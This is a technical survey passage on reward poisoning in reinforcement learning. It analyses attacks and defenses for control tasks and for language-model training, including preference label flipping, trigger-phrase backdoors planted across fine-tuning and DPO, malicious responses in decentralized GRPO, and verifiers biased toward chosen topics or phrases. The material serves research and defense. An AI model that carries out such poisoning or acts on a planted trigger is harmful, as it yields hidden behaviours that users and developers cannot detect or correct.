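A learner might face either of two worlds, each with two actions, G and B. In the clean world, G gives a reward of 0, B gives 1, and nobody alters the rewards. In the poisoned world, G gives 1 and B gives 0, but an attacker subtracts 1 from the reward for G and adds 1 to the reward for B. Any algorithm behaves the same way in both worlds because it receives the same data. If it takes B on a share p of steps, its true reward averages p per step in the clean world and 1 − p in the poisoned one. These averages add up to 1, so in at least one of the worlds it earns no more than half of what it could. More training doesn't help, because the new data are also the same in both worlds.

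*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proves a general version of this result, which covers false rewards from any cause, including attackers, software bugs and faulty sensors. The proof pairs every task with a mirror image, in which a true reward of r becomes 1 − r and the corruption changes so that the observed rewards stay the same. A policy's true returns in the two tasks add up to the number of steps. If every kind of corruption is possible, every learner's worst-case loss is therefore at least half the largest loss any learner could suffer.

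Every defense has to rule out one of the two worlds. In the tasks that Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues class as intrinsically robust, the shared features rule one out. The other defenses assume a limit on the attack, a particular kind of attacker, or access to some true rewards.

### Limiting the number of false rewards

Everitt and colleagues show that assuming most states' observed rewards are true isn't enough to protect a learner, even one that knows some may be false and tries to work out the true ones. In their example, the learner can move to any state and stay there, and at most two states have false rewards. Once it has visited every state, it settles in the one it believes is best. But the data also fits a task in which that state has the lowest true reward, while the state with the lowest observed reward has a true reward of 1. With ten states, the learner can lose 0.9 per step,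 out of a maximum of 1.

The difficulty is that only the state itself reports its reward, so nothing can contradict a false report. Everitt and colleagues therefore let the learner receive reports about a state's reward while it is in other states. For example, a robot in the kitchen could ask a person whether standing in the shower is worth anything. If at most q states give false reports, the learner can find the true reward in either of two ways:

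- It gets a report from a state known to be safe, such as the laboratory.
- It gets reports from more than 2q states and takes a majority vote.

If two of five reports are false, for instance, the three true ones still agree and form a majority. The same reasoning applies to a developer who adds a second reward source. If an attacker may control one of the two, the developer can tell from a disagreement that something is wrong, but not which source to believe. A third source lets the developer go with the majority, as long as the attacker can't control two of the three.

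When no extra reports are available, Everitt and colleagues suggest choosing less greedily. Their "quantilizing" learner visits every state, picks one at random from all those with an observed reward above some threshold, and stays there. If a fraction f of states is corrupt, a suitable threshold limits the average loss per step to

1 − (1 − √f)²

The bound is about 0.06 if 0.1% of states are corrupt, 0.19 at 1%, and 0.53 at 10%. It requires a task in which many states have high rewards and the learner can stay in any state. Everitt and colleagues extend the method to tasks where the learner can't stay put, but they describe that version as unsuitable for practical use. Adding random actions, as ε-greedy exploration does, gives no similar protection, because if most actions lead to a corrupt state, a random action usually does too.

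### Limiting the total corruption

A second line of research assumes that the total amount of corruption, C, over T episodes of training is limited. Its algorithms explore enough that the corruption can't distort their learning for long, even though they don't identify the false rewards. Their guarantees bound how much true reward the algorithms lose.

*Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (2019) began this work for tasks with many steps, and Chen, Du and Jamieson (2021), in *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, tightened the bounds. Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2021), in *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning*, then proved that, for tasks with a finite table of states and actions, a learner can keep its total loss to roughly

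min(1/gap, √T) + C

The gap is the difference in return between the best policy and the second best. The formula leaves out logarithms and factors for the size of the task, and it assumes returns are scaled so that a learner can earn at most 1 per episode. The learner doesn't need to know C. It runs several copies of a robust algorithm, each assuming a different value of C, and chooses among them during training. A copy that assumes more corruption is safer but wastes more episodes on exploration.

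The table compares the three results for a million episodes, using √T for the first term. The total loss cannot exceed a million, so a bound above that guarantees nothing.

| Total corruption C | 2019 result: (1 + C)√T + C² | Chen, Du and Jamieson: √T + C² | Wei, Dann and Zimmert: √T + C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11,100 | 1,100 | 1,010 |
| 100 | 111,000 | 11,000 | 1,100 |
| 1,000 | no guarantee | no guarantee | 2,000 |
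| 100,000 | no guarantee | no guarantee | 101,000 |
| 1,000,000 | no guarantee | no guarantee | no guarantee |

The older bounds guarantee nothing once C reaches about √T, which here means corruption in one episode out of a thousand, but the newest bound remains useful until C approaches T.

These results are consistent with the attacks in earlier sections, where an attacker ruins a learner with a total alteration that grows only like log T. C, like the corruption measure in the robust bandit model mentioned earlier, also counts changes the attacker would have made to the rewards of actions the learner didn't take. The penalty attack on G might therefore alter only eight rewards in ten million steps while C is close to T, which is too large for the theorem to guarantee anything.

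The theorem is more useful against an attacker who can reach only some episodes. Suppose hostile users control 1% of a million sessions on a recommendation site. Then C is at most 10,000, and the bound is about 11,000, or 1.1% of the total.

The protection is weaker when a learner relies on shared features instead of a table. Wei and colleagues show that straightforward extensions of standard algorithms, including LSVI-UCB, can then lose an amount proportional to √(CT). At C = 100 and a million episodes, that is about 10,000 instead of 1,100. Their own algorithm restores the better bound, but it isn't computationally efficient.

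Research on "adversarial MDPs" addresses a different problem, though its guarantees sound stronger. In that setting, an opponent may choose a new reward function for every episode, and good algorithms still have low regret. But the regret is measured using the opponent's rewards, so a learner that followed poisoned rewards could also have low regret.

### Assuming the attacker makes the smallest change

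An attacker who alters the rewards as little as possible leaves a pattern that can help the defender. Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, use that pattern to narrow down what the true rewards could have been.

Their attacker edits the reward table once, making the smallest change (measured by the sum of squares) that lets the target policy win by a margin ε. The learner receives the altered table and the true transition probabilities. It solves

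maximize, over policies π, the lowest true score that π could have

where the lowest score is over all reward tables that the smallest attack would have turned into the observed one. (The score is the return multiplied by 1 − γ, so a constant reward of 0.5 gives a score of 0.5.)

The two-action task shows how this works. The true rewards are 1 for G and 0 for B, and the attacker wants B to win by 0.1. The smallest attack lowers G by 0.55 and raises B by 0.55, so the learner observes 0.45 for G and 0.55 for B. The learner knows that a smallest attack would have moved both rewards by the same amount x, so the true rewards must be 0.45 + x and 0.55 − x, for some x of at least zero. If it takes G with probability p, its true score is

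p(0.45 + x) + (1 − p)(0.55 − x) = 0.55 − 0.1p + (2p − 1)x

When p is below one half, a large x could make this score arbitrarily low. When p is one half or more, the worst case is x = 0, and the guaranteed score is 0.55 − 0.1p. The best choice is therefore p = 0.5, which guarantees a score of 0.5. A learner without the defense would always choose B and earn nothing.

The same reasoning applies to tasks with many states. The learner looks for policies that differ from the target in one state and score exactly ε below it. A smallest attack stops as soon as it reaches the margin, so these are the only policies whose scores it could have lowered. Each of these policies has its own unknown x, and the defense only considers policies for which a larger x cannot lower the true score. Standard software can solve the resulting problem efficiently.

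Banihashem and colleagues prove that the resulting policy's true score is at least as high as its observed score. Observed scores are normally unreliable during an attack, but this one can be used as a lower limit on the true score.

On a chain of four states in which actions sometimes fail, the defense had a true score of 0.03, compared with −0.42 for the target policy and 0.34 for the best policy. (The paper's caption reverses the target's two scores, but the comparison only makes sense if −0.42 is the true one.) The defense also improved on the target policy in a navigation task with 9 states and a grid with 18, as long as the learner didn't underestimate ε.

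That condition is a serious weakness because the learner doesn't know ε and has to set an upper limit on it. If the limit is too low, the defense detects nothing suspicious and the learner adopts the attacker's policy. In the two-action task, an attacker who expects a limit of 0.2 can defeat the defense completely by using a margin of 0.21, which means changing each reward by 0.605 instead of 0.55, a 10% increase.

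Setting a very high limit reduces the learner's reward when there is no attack. If the true rewards are 0 for G and 1 for B, a learner that allows for any margin takes each action half of the time and gets an average reward of 0.5 instead of 1. This is the same compromise as in the two worlds at the start of the section. For some tasks with several states, the defense can even do worse than the target policy.

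The guarantee also doesn't cover the penalty attacks that suit online learners, because they leave the target's rewards alone and so aren't the smallest change to the table. When Banihashem and colleagues added random noise to the rewards after the attack, the defense did worse because it could no longer identify which policies trailed by exactly ε, but it still did better than no defense. A learner that has to estimate rewards from samples would always face some noise of this kind.

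### When the attacker studies the defense

If the right setting of a defense depends on the attacker, the learner can try to discover it by experience. Nika, Singla and Radanovic (2023), in *Online Defense Strategies for Reinforcement Learning Against Adaptive Reward Poisoning*, treat this as a repeated game. Each round goes as follows:

1. The attacker chooses an attack setting, such as the margin ε, and the learner chooses a defense setting, such as its limit on ε.
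2. The environment produces a new reward table, and the attacker alters it.
3. The learner sees the altered table and uses its defense to compute a policy.
4. The attacker sees the learner's policy and its way of choosing settings. The learner sees the true score of its policy.

Both sides then adjust. The attacker has no budget limit and can learn from every earlier round.

Nika and colleagues' first algorithm, Exp3-DARP, gives more weight to defense settings that have produced high true scores, but keeps trying the others in case the attacker changes its approach. With D settings and T rounds, its total regret is at most of the order of √(T · D · ln D). Ignoring the constant, this bound with ten settings gives an average regret per round of about 0.48 after 100 rounds and 0.05 after 10,000, for scores between 0 and 1. They prove that no defense can improve on the √T growth when the rewards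 can follow any sequence. If the true reward tables are random draws from a fixed distribution, their second algorithm does better, especially when the attacker changes its strategy slowly. They also prove that regret can grow in proportion to T for defenses that ignore the altered rewards or how the attacker produces them.

Regret here compares the learner with the best single setting in hindsight. If every available setting gives a poor policy, the learner can have no regret and still perform badly.

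The more important assumption is in step 4, where the learner sees the true score of its policy after every round. It therefore no longer depends only on the altered rewards, and the algorithm would fail if the attacker could falsify the score as well. Still, the algorithm shows that one trusted score per round can be enough to choose a defense, even when every entry in the reward table may be false.

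### Paying to check some rewards

Trusted rewards are usually scarce, so the learner should use as few as possible. *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2021) shows how many a bandit learner needs.

Their simplest method, Secure-ETC, has two phases. In the first, the learner tries the arms and verifies every reward until it is confident which arm is best. In the second, it always chooses that arm and ignores all further rewards. An attacker can't affect either phase, because the learner uses only verified rewards.

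For two arms whose average rewards differ by Δ, the number of checks is proportional to (log T)/Δ². Leaving out the constant, a gap of 0.1 requires about 1,400 checks in a million rounds and about 2,100 in a billion. However much the attacker alters the rewards, the learner's regret grows only like log T, as it would without an attack. Rangi and colleagues prove that no learner can achieve this if its number of checks grows more slowly than log T. They also give a version, Secure-UCB, that mixes checking with ordinary learning instead of separating them.

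When the gap between arms is small, the learner needs many checks to tell them apart. Rangi and colleagues prove that if the learner can make only N checks and the attacker has no limit, then with K arms there is always a task on which the learner loses at least an amount proportional to T · √(K/N). To halve this loss, the learner needs four times as many checks. The hard tasks are those where the arms differ by slightly too little for N checks to distinguish them.

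The learner can do better if the attacker is limited too. If the total alteration is at most C and the learner has B checks, another algorithm by Rangi and colleagues has a regret of roughly min(C, T/√B) over T rounds. With a million rounds and 10,000 checks, the regret is at most roughly 10,000, however large C is. This result assumes that the attacker decides on its alterations before seeing which arm the learner chooses. Rangi and colleagues leave open whether there is an efficient method against an attacker who sees the choice first and whose budget is unknown.

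They also leave the extension to tasks with many states for future work. The idea is easy to apply to a small task with fixed rewards. The five-state chain, for example, has eight combinations of state and action, so eight checks would reveal the whole reward table, and the learner could then ignore the reward channel. But it would have to reach the leftmost state to check the rewards there. A robot with continuous movements has infinitely many states, so its developer would have to infer most rewards from the few that someone had checked.

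A learner might also be able to rely on earlier training that the attacker couldn't corrupt. *Can In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies a transformer that is trained in advance on many tasks and then learns a new one from the actions and rewards in its input, without changing its weights. The attacker can falsify rewards only at that later stage. The paper's training protocol is meant to make the model behave like a corruption-robust algorithm when rewards are false. The defense assumes the earlier training was clean, so it doesn't help against an attacker who was present from the start.

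### Protecting the rewards on their way to the learner

A developer can try to stop the attacker from altering rewards, rather than make the learner tolerate false ones. Rangi and colleagues suggest a secure channel between the environment and the learner as one way to obtain verified rewards, but note that it is usually expensive.

One standard tool is a message authentication code. The environment uses a secret key to compute a short code from each reward, and sends the code with the reward. The learner has the same key, so it can recompute the code and reject any reward that doesn't match. The code should also cover the episode, the step and the action. Otherwise an attacker could replace a reward with a genuine one from another step.

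An attacker who can't forge a reward may still be able to block it. If the learner treats a missing reward as 0, the attacker can make G look worthless by blocking every reward for it, and the attack succeeds if B has a positive reward. Skipping the update is also unsafe, because the learner's estimate for G then never improves. The safest response is to stop training and investigate.

Authentication proves only where a reward came from. It doesn't detect a hostile user who clicks on bad recommendations, a compromised scoring service that has the key, or malicious software that changes the reward after the learner has checked it. Authentication therefore needs to cover the whole path from the original event to the learner's update.

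Comparing two independent logs can reveal an alteration that authentication misses. The environment writes each reward to storage that the training program can't change, and the learner records the reward it used in its update. The difference between the two logs is the perturbation. Comparing every entry takes little computation if both logs are complete, but it may be possible to check the original events only for a sample.

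The sample then has to include the actions the learner rarely takes. In the two-action task with shrinking exploration, the penalty attack alters about eight rewards in ten million steps, so an auditor who checks 1,000 random steps has less than a 0.1% chance of finding one. Checking a single step on which the learner took G reveals the attack.

The evidence for these controls comes mainly from general computer security, where authentication has a long track record. No published experiment seems to measure how well they protect a reinforcement learner. The 2025 survey by Wu and colleagues lists adversarial training, competitive training, robust learning, adversarial detection and defensive distillation as the main defenses, none of which secures the reward channel.

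### Filters for unusual rewards

Another approach, which takes less computation, is to look for rewards that seem out of place. Tashman and Cherkaoui (2026), in *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS*, tested such a defense on a simulated radio network, where the learner controls a surface that reflects signals toward their receivers. Their defense clips rewards to a fixed range and uses their mean and variance to filter out anomalies. They report that it maintains the network's performance under attack, and they present its low computing needs as its advantage over earlier defenses.

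Such a filter can remove a crude attack, but it can also remove the reward that the learner most needs. Suppose a task gives a reward of 1 on a fraction f of steps and −0.1 on the rest. The reward of 1 is √((1 − f)/f) standard deviations above the average, so a filter that rejects anything more than three standard deviations away will discard it whenever f is below 10%. Early in training, a learner on the five-state chain could reach the goal less often than that, and the filter would discard the reward for reaching it even with no attacker.

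The filter also can't detect false rewards that look ordinary. Rangi and colleagues analyze an attack that changes the reward for every non-target arm to 0 and leaves the target arm alone. On a news site where a click counts as 1 and no click as 0, the attacker reports that nobody clicked on any article except the target. Every reward is within the normal range, yet the attack defeats any bandit algorithm with logarithmic regret, and the expected number of alterations also grows only logarithmically.

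### Testing against an attack that works

The attack in Tashman and Cherkaoui's study inverts or rescales the rewards. Tests with inverted or random rewards are common because they are easy to run, but passing one is weak evidence that a defense works, since many learners withstand such attacks without a defense.

Suppose readers click on article G 60% of the time and on article B 40% of the time. If an attacker reverses a random 10% of the results, the observed rates become 58% and 42%, and the learner still chooses G. If the attacker instead reports every click on G as no click, the observed rates are 0% and 40%, and the learner chooses B. The table gives the true click rate of the article the learner settles on, with and without a filter that only accepts rewards between 0 and 1:

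| | No attack | Random 10% reversed | Clicks on G erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| Range filter | 60% | 60% | 40% |

A study that reported only the first two columns of the second row would conclude that the filter protects the learner perfectly. The first row shows that the filter had no effect. A useful test therefore needs an attack that does serious damage to the same learner without the defense, and it has to measure that damage in clean return. (Corrections for random errors in a verifier, which the next section covers, have the same limitation if an attacker chooses the errors.)

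Even a damaging attack may be too easy a test of a defense if its designer didn't know about that defense. The tests on the five-state chain showed how much an attack can improve when it responds to the learner, and an attacker who knows the defense can respond to that too. An attacker facing the method of Banihashem and colleagues should try margins above the learner's limit. One facing a variance filter should keep the false rewards within the usual spread, and one facing an auditor who checks random steps should alter the rewards only for rare actions.

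Some of this testing could be replaced by a mathematical proof that the damage from any attack within a stated budget stays below some limit. Tashman and Cherkaoui cite one method that provides such a guarantee for learners that train on stored data. It uses differential privacy, which adds random noise to limit the influence of individual records. In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Park, Fazel and Dvijotham point out that most existing guarantees against data poisoning assume the attacker alters a fraction of the data before training begins. They study guarantees for online learning, where the attacker can adapt as training continues.

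Researchers have published far more attacks than defenses. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) reviews work on standard reinforcement learning and cites more than ten papers on poisoning attacks, some as recent as 2025, but only three that propose defenses, the latest from 2023.

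## Are language models trained with rewards exposed in the same way?

Language models trained with rewards can also learn from false ones, but the attacker usually intervenes at a different point. In the control tasks of earlier sections, the attacker altered rewards on their way to the learner. Most published attacks on language models instead corrupt the data that determines the reward, such as people's judgments about which of two answers is better, so the reward is already wrong when it is calculated.

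### Where a language model's reward comes from

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In MDP terms, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. The reward usually arrives once, at the end of the response, and has two main sources.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to give scores that fit these choices. It usually assumes that

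probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

so a response that scores 2 points higher should win 88% of the time. An algorithm such as PPO then trains the language model to earn high scores, with a penalty for straying too far from its starting point. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model on the comparisons themselves.

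In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program called a verifier compares the model's final answer with an answer key or runs its code against tests. The reward is typically 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. When no simple program can check the response, developers often use another language model as the judge.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifier errors and finds four places where errors enter. The answer key may be wrong, the software may misread the answer, the checker may misjudge it, or the model in training may be able to alter the checker. The last is reward tampering, but an outside attacker could exploit the other three.

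An attacker could also change the finished score just before the update. Authenticating the score would prevent that, but it wouldn't help against a reward model that learned from false labels. Clean evaluation is also harder in RLHF, because the true reward is what people really think of a response. A tester needs either people to read the responses or a reward model trained on trustworthy labels.

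### What an attacker has to change in GRPO

Much RLVR training uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes several responses to one prompt, and the algorithm converts each reward into an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

A positive advantage makes every token in that response more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. Suppose the model writes four answers and only the first is right:

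| Change to the rewards | Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| Add 5 to all four | 6, 5, 5, 5 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| Move the 1 to the second answer | 0, 1, 0, 0 | −0.58, 1.73, −0.58, −0.58 |
| Invert all four | 0, 1, 1, 1 | −1.73, 0.58, 0.58, 0.58 |
| Accept one wrong answer as well | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, −1, −1 |
| Reject the right answer | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
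| Give one wrong answer 100 | 1, 100, 0, 0 | −0.56, 1.73, −0.59, −0.59 |

Adding 5 changes nothing, because the average rises by 5 as well. The attacker could even add a different amount for every prompt. In a control task, that could lure the learner toward the states with the largest bonuses, but a language model doesn't choose its prompts, and GRPO compares each response only with others to the same prompt. An attacker must therefore change the differences within a group. (An exception is a program that clips rewards afterwards. If it cuts every reward above 1 down to 1, adding 5 makes all four rewards equal, and the model learns nothing from that prompt.)

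The last row shows that huge perturbations gain the attacker little. In a group of G responses, no advantage can exceed √(G − 1), which is about 1.73 when G is 4. This limit comes from dividing by the standard deviation. The variant Dr. GRPO leaves out that division, so the false reward of 100 would produce an advantage of 74.75.

### Flipping preference labels

Suppose people prefer polite replies to insulting ones 88% of the time, which gives polite replies a lead of 2 points in the reward model. An attacker who flips a random quarter of these labels reduces the apparent preference to 69% and the lead to 0.8. Flipping half of them removes the lead, and flipping all of them turns it into a deficit of 2. If only a few comparisons in the data set involve insults, the attacker can flip all of those and leave most of the data unchanged.

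*LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (Entezami and Naseh, 2025) tests an attack of this kind by the supplier of the training software. In the scenario, a user who wants to make a language model less hateful uploads comparisons to a malicious platform. A classifier on the platform finds the comparisons that involve hate speech, and the platform swaps the preferred and rejected responses in some or all of them. The platform then trains the reward model and the language model as usual.

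Flipping every targeted label reduced the overall accuracy of a reward model based on DistilBERT from 65.74% to 59.08%, and of one based on GPT-2 from 66.65% to 63.36%. A user who checked only overall accuracy, and had no clean model for comparison, might well assume that the GPT-2 reward model was just mediocre. Entezami and Naseh report that the attack steered language models toward undesirable behavior on the targeted topics. Someone who controls the platform could also falsify the final scores, but flipping the labels requires no changes to the rest of the software.

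In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) work out which labels to flip when the learner applies DPO to a stored data set. They study log-linear policies, which score each response by a weighted sum of fixed features, so training changes only the weights.

For such a policy, flipping a label has the same effect whatever the model has learned so far. If the model currently gives probability p to the choice in a label, the honest label pushes the weights toward that choice with strength 1 − p, and the flipped label pushes them the other way with strength p. The flip therefore changes the push by (1 − p) + p = 1, multiplied by a DPO setting, β, and by the difference between the two responses' features. The attacker can calculate the effect of each flip in advance and look for a set of flips whose effects add up to the push that makes the target policy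 best.

If the features of each response form a vector of length at most 1, then

number of flips ≥ size of the required push / 2β

For a required push of 2 and β = 0.1, the attacker needs at least 10 flips, and 10 would be enough only if they all pushed in exactly the right direction. If no flip has a strength above 0.2 and no two directions have a cosine similarity above 0.1, a second bound raises the minimum to 28. A varied data set is therefore harder to poison, at least for this kind of policy.

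Finding the smallest set of flips is computationally hard in general, but Yang and colleagues did it quickly on a small problem. They took 50 comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences data set, flipped seven chosen at random, and used the resulting policy as the target. Both of their search methods recovered those seven flips, one in 0.69 seconds and the other in about 0.00014 seconds. The retrained policy was 0.224 away from the clean policy and 0.012 away from the target.

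The researchers built the target by flipping seven labels, or 14% of the total, so a solution was certain to exist. The test shows that an attacker can find the right flips, but not how many they would need to reach a harmful target of their own choice. In a full neural network, the effect of a flip also changes as the model learns, so the attacker can't simply add up the effects in advance.

### Poisoning more than one training stage

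Developers usually train a language model on example responses (supervised fine-tuning) before training it on preferences. The two data sets may come from different suppliers. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when an attacker poisons both.

They tried to plant a backdoor that makes the model comply with harmful requests whenever the prompt contains a certain phrase. As with the backdoors in control agents, an evaluation that never uses the phrase would miss the backdoor. The attacker adds the phrase to some harmful requests in the fine-tuning data and replaces the refusals with harmful answers. The attacker also adds it to some prompts in the preference data and swaps the preferred and rejected responses. They tested the attack on Llama-3 8B and three sizes of Qwen3.

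Poisoning 2% of the refusal examples gave the backdoor a success rate above 90% after fine-tuning. Clean preference training then brought it close to zero, so the first attack seemed to have failed. These are the results for the smallest Qwen3 model after DPO:

| Refusal examples poisoned | Preference pairs poisoned | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | 0% | 0% |
| 0% | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
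| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that splitting a fixed budget of 1.5% works better than using it all on one stage. However, the 1.5% figure adds percentages of two different data sets. 0.5% of the 4,500 refusal examples is only about 23 examples, and the total number of altered examples differs between the second and third rows.

The difference was greater when Sanderson and colleagues used a reward model and PPO instead of DPO. Poisoning either 5% of the reward model's preference pairs or the fine-tuning data alone had almost no effect. Poisoning both restored the backdoor in the larger models, but not in the smallest Qwen3 model. They call this the "single-attacker illusion" because testing each stage separately would suggest that both attacks are harmless.

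The order of the stages also matters. A clean DPO stage between fine-tuning and PPO largely suppressed the backdoor planted during fine-tuning, and poisoning the reward model could no longer revive it. A backdoor planted during DPO was more likely to survive PPO.

### Can an attacker poison GRPO without preference labels?

Sanderson and colleagues left GRPO out of their experiments, arguing that it is robust to preference poisoning because it uses a rule-based check instead of preference labels. This holds as long as the reward comes from a rule and not from a model trained on people's preferences. But someone still has to supply the prompts, the answer key and the verifier. *Backdoors in RLVR* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small amount of poisoned training data can plant a backdoor without any change to the verifier.

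Sanderson and colleagues also note an exception for training spread across computers whose owners don't trust each other. GRPO suits this arrangement because many participants can answer prompts at the same time and exchange their responses as plain text. In *Hail to the Thief*, Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen show that a malicious participant can poison the others' models through the responses it shares.

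The preprint *Hail to the Thief* (2025) gives the example of a response that includes the false calculation "2 = 5" but reaches the correct final answer. An honest participant checks the answer and correctly assigns a reward of 1. If the other three responses in the group are wrong, this one has an advantage of 1.73, which GRPO applies to all its tokens, including "2 = 5". The honest participant's model then learns to repeat the false calculation along with the useful reasoning.

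The preprint measures success by how often the honest participants' responses include the malicious text. According to *Hail to the Thief*, Gensyn's blog post about the work, honest models can start to produce the attacker's chosen text after as few as 20 iterations.

Withholding the answer key from participants doesn't stop the attack. The attacker can have a model solve the problem several times, take the most common answer, and include it in a malicious response.

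Every reward in this attack is correct by the checker's standard, because the checker evaluates only the final answer and gives a 1 to any response that gets it right, even a malicious one. Securing the reward channel therefore wouldn't help, just as it didn't help against the hostile game opponents described earlier. A participant who wants protection has to inspect the whole response. The preprint tests two defenses for honest participants, one based on a model's output probabilities and the other on a judge.

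### How much accidental error can training tolerate?

Verifiers make many mistakes even without an attacker. They may reject a correct fraction because the answer key has a decimal, or accept a broken program because there are too few tests. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, measured how much of this error a model can tolerate. They trained models to write short Python programs for 374 problems and reversed some of the test results. They then evaluated each model on 90 other problems with an unaltered verifier.

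In the main experiment, each error reversed every test result for a whole group of responses. A Qwen3 8B model trained without errors scored 0.890. With errors in up to 20% of groups, the average score stayed within one percentage point of that. It fell by 1.4 points at 25%, 2.0 points at 30%, and much more at 40% and above. The uncertainty is larger than the differences at 30% and below. At 20%, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

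GRPO explains most of this tolerance. Inverting the rewards of a whole group reverses the sign of every advantage, as in the table of four answers. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage shrinks to 1 − 2p times its true value, as the average reward does when an attacker reverses rewards at random in a control task.

At p = 0.2, the average update is 60% of its normal size and still points in the right direction. At p = 0.5, the uncorrupted and inverted updates cancel.

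Errors that affect single responses do more harm. With a 10% error rate, the final scores were:

| What each error reverses | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| All results for a group | 0.883 | 0.895 |
| One test, for every response in the group | 0.881 | 0.869 |
| All tests for one response | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| One test for one response | 0.852 | 0.864 |

If errors occur independently in 10% of responses, they affect at least one response in 57% of groups of eight, while inverting whole groups at the same rate affects only 10% of groups. An error in a single response also changes the order within the group instead of reversing it, so these errors don't cancel out as well. Most of the single-response results come from one or two training runs, so the exact differences are uncertain.

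The errors in these experiments were redrawn each time a problem came up, so the model being trained usually received the correct result on another pass. A real verifier tends to repeat the same errors. When Plesner and colleagues used a 4-billion-parameter language model to predict the test results, the true score peaked at 0.704 and fell to 0.652 by the end, while the rewards based on those predictions kept rising.

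Other studies have found even greater tolerance. Gupta and Joshi cite one in which a Qwen2.5 7B model scored 72.02% on a mathematics test after training with false rewards on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.85% without errors. A Llama model in the same study collapsed when 30% of the questions had false rewards. Gupta and Joshi warn that Qwen models dominate this research, appearing in 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model. One Qwen model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, improved by 21.4 percentage points on the same test when its rewards were completely random, compared with 29.1 points with true rewards. The causes are still disputed, but the model may have already seen the test questions. A high score after noisy training therefore doesn't prove that the model learned from the rewards.

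### Correcting for known error rates

If developers know how often a verifier errs, they can adjust for it. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two methods. Let f be the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts and m the share of right answers that it rejects. The first method replaces the observed reward with

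corrected reward = (observed reward − f) / (1 − f − m)

With f = 0.1 and m = 0.2, an accepted answer gets a corrected reward of 0.9 / 0.7 = 1.286 and a rejected one gets −0.1 / 0.7 = −0.143. The verifier accepts right answers 80% of the time, so right answers average 0.8 × 1.286 − 0.2 × 0.143 = 1. It accepts wrong answers 10% of the time, so wrong answers average 0.1 × 1.286 − 0.9 × 0.143 = 0. Both averages equal the true rewards.

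Applying this correction before GRPO calculates its advantages would have no effect, because the correction only shifts and stretches the rewards, and GRPO removes both changes, just as it removes an added 5. Cai and colleagues therefore use the corrected values in place of the normal advantages.

The second method requires only m. It gives accepted answers a weight of m and rejected answers a weight of m − 1, or 0.2 and −0.8 in the example. Right answers then average 0 and wrong ones average −0.7, so on average training pushes the model in the right direction, away from wrong answers. During training, a small language model rechecks a sample of the rejected answers to estimate m.

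With a real rule-based checker, the second method raised average scores on six mathematics tests by 1.4 to 2.4 percentage points, depending on the model. In a simulation where the error rate depended on the format of the answer, uncorrected training reduced the average score from 20.3% to 17.6%, while the two methods raised it to 31.2% and 31.9%.

However, the proofs assume that every right answer has the same chance of rejection and every wrong answer the same chance of acceptance. An attacker can choose errors that break this assumption while keeping the overall rates the same. Suppose the verifier accepts a wrong answer exactly when it contains a certain phrase, and 10% of wrong answers contain it. The overall f is still 0.1, but the first method increases the false reward for each of those answers to 1.286.

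Gupta and Joshi report that the second method also failed when the wrong entries in an answer key were mistakes the model tended to make, even though the method had the true error rates. An attacker who could edit the key would have good reason to choose those mistakes. Gupta and Joshi found no test of either method against false rewards that a model can learn to trigger.

### Why random errors are a poor guide to chosen ones

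Suppose a model trains on 1,000 programming prompts, 100 of which involve encryption. Random errors that invert 10% of all groups leave the average advantage at 80% of its true size on every topic. An attacker can invert the same number of groups by reversing all the encryption prompts and nothing else:

| | Average advantage on encryption | Average advantage on other topics |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors in 10% of groups | 0.8 × true value | 0.8 × true value |
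| All encryption groups inverted | −1 × true value | 1 × true value |

Training now favors bad encryption code, while the model learns everything else from true rewards. The attacker doesn't need to corrupt the full 10%. Inverting 60 of the 100 encryption groups, or 6% of the training data, would still make the average advantage on that topic −0.2 times its true value. So the finding that a model tolerates 20% random error doesn't show whether it would tolerate errors that an attacker places in a chosen 6%.

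An attacker can also choose a feature of the response instead of a topic. Suppose a compromised checker accepts any response that contains a particular phrase. If the model rarely uses the phrase, the checker will make few errors at first. But on a hard question, a response with the phrase may be the only one in a group of eight to pass. Its advantage is then √7, or about 2.65, and the model becomes more likely to use the phrase again. Once all eight responses contain the phrase, they all receive a reward of 1 and every advantage is zero, so the rewards do not discourage the model from using it.

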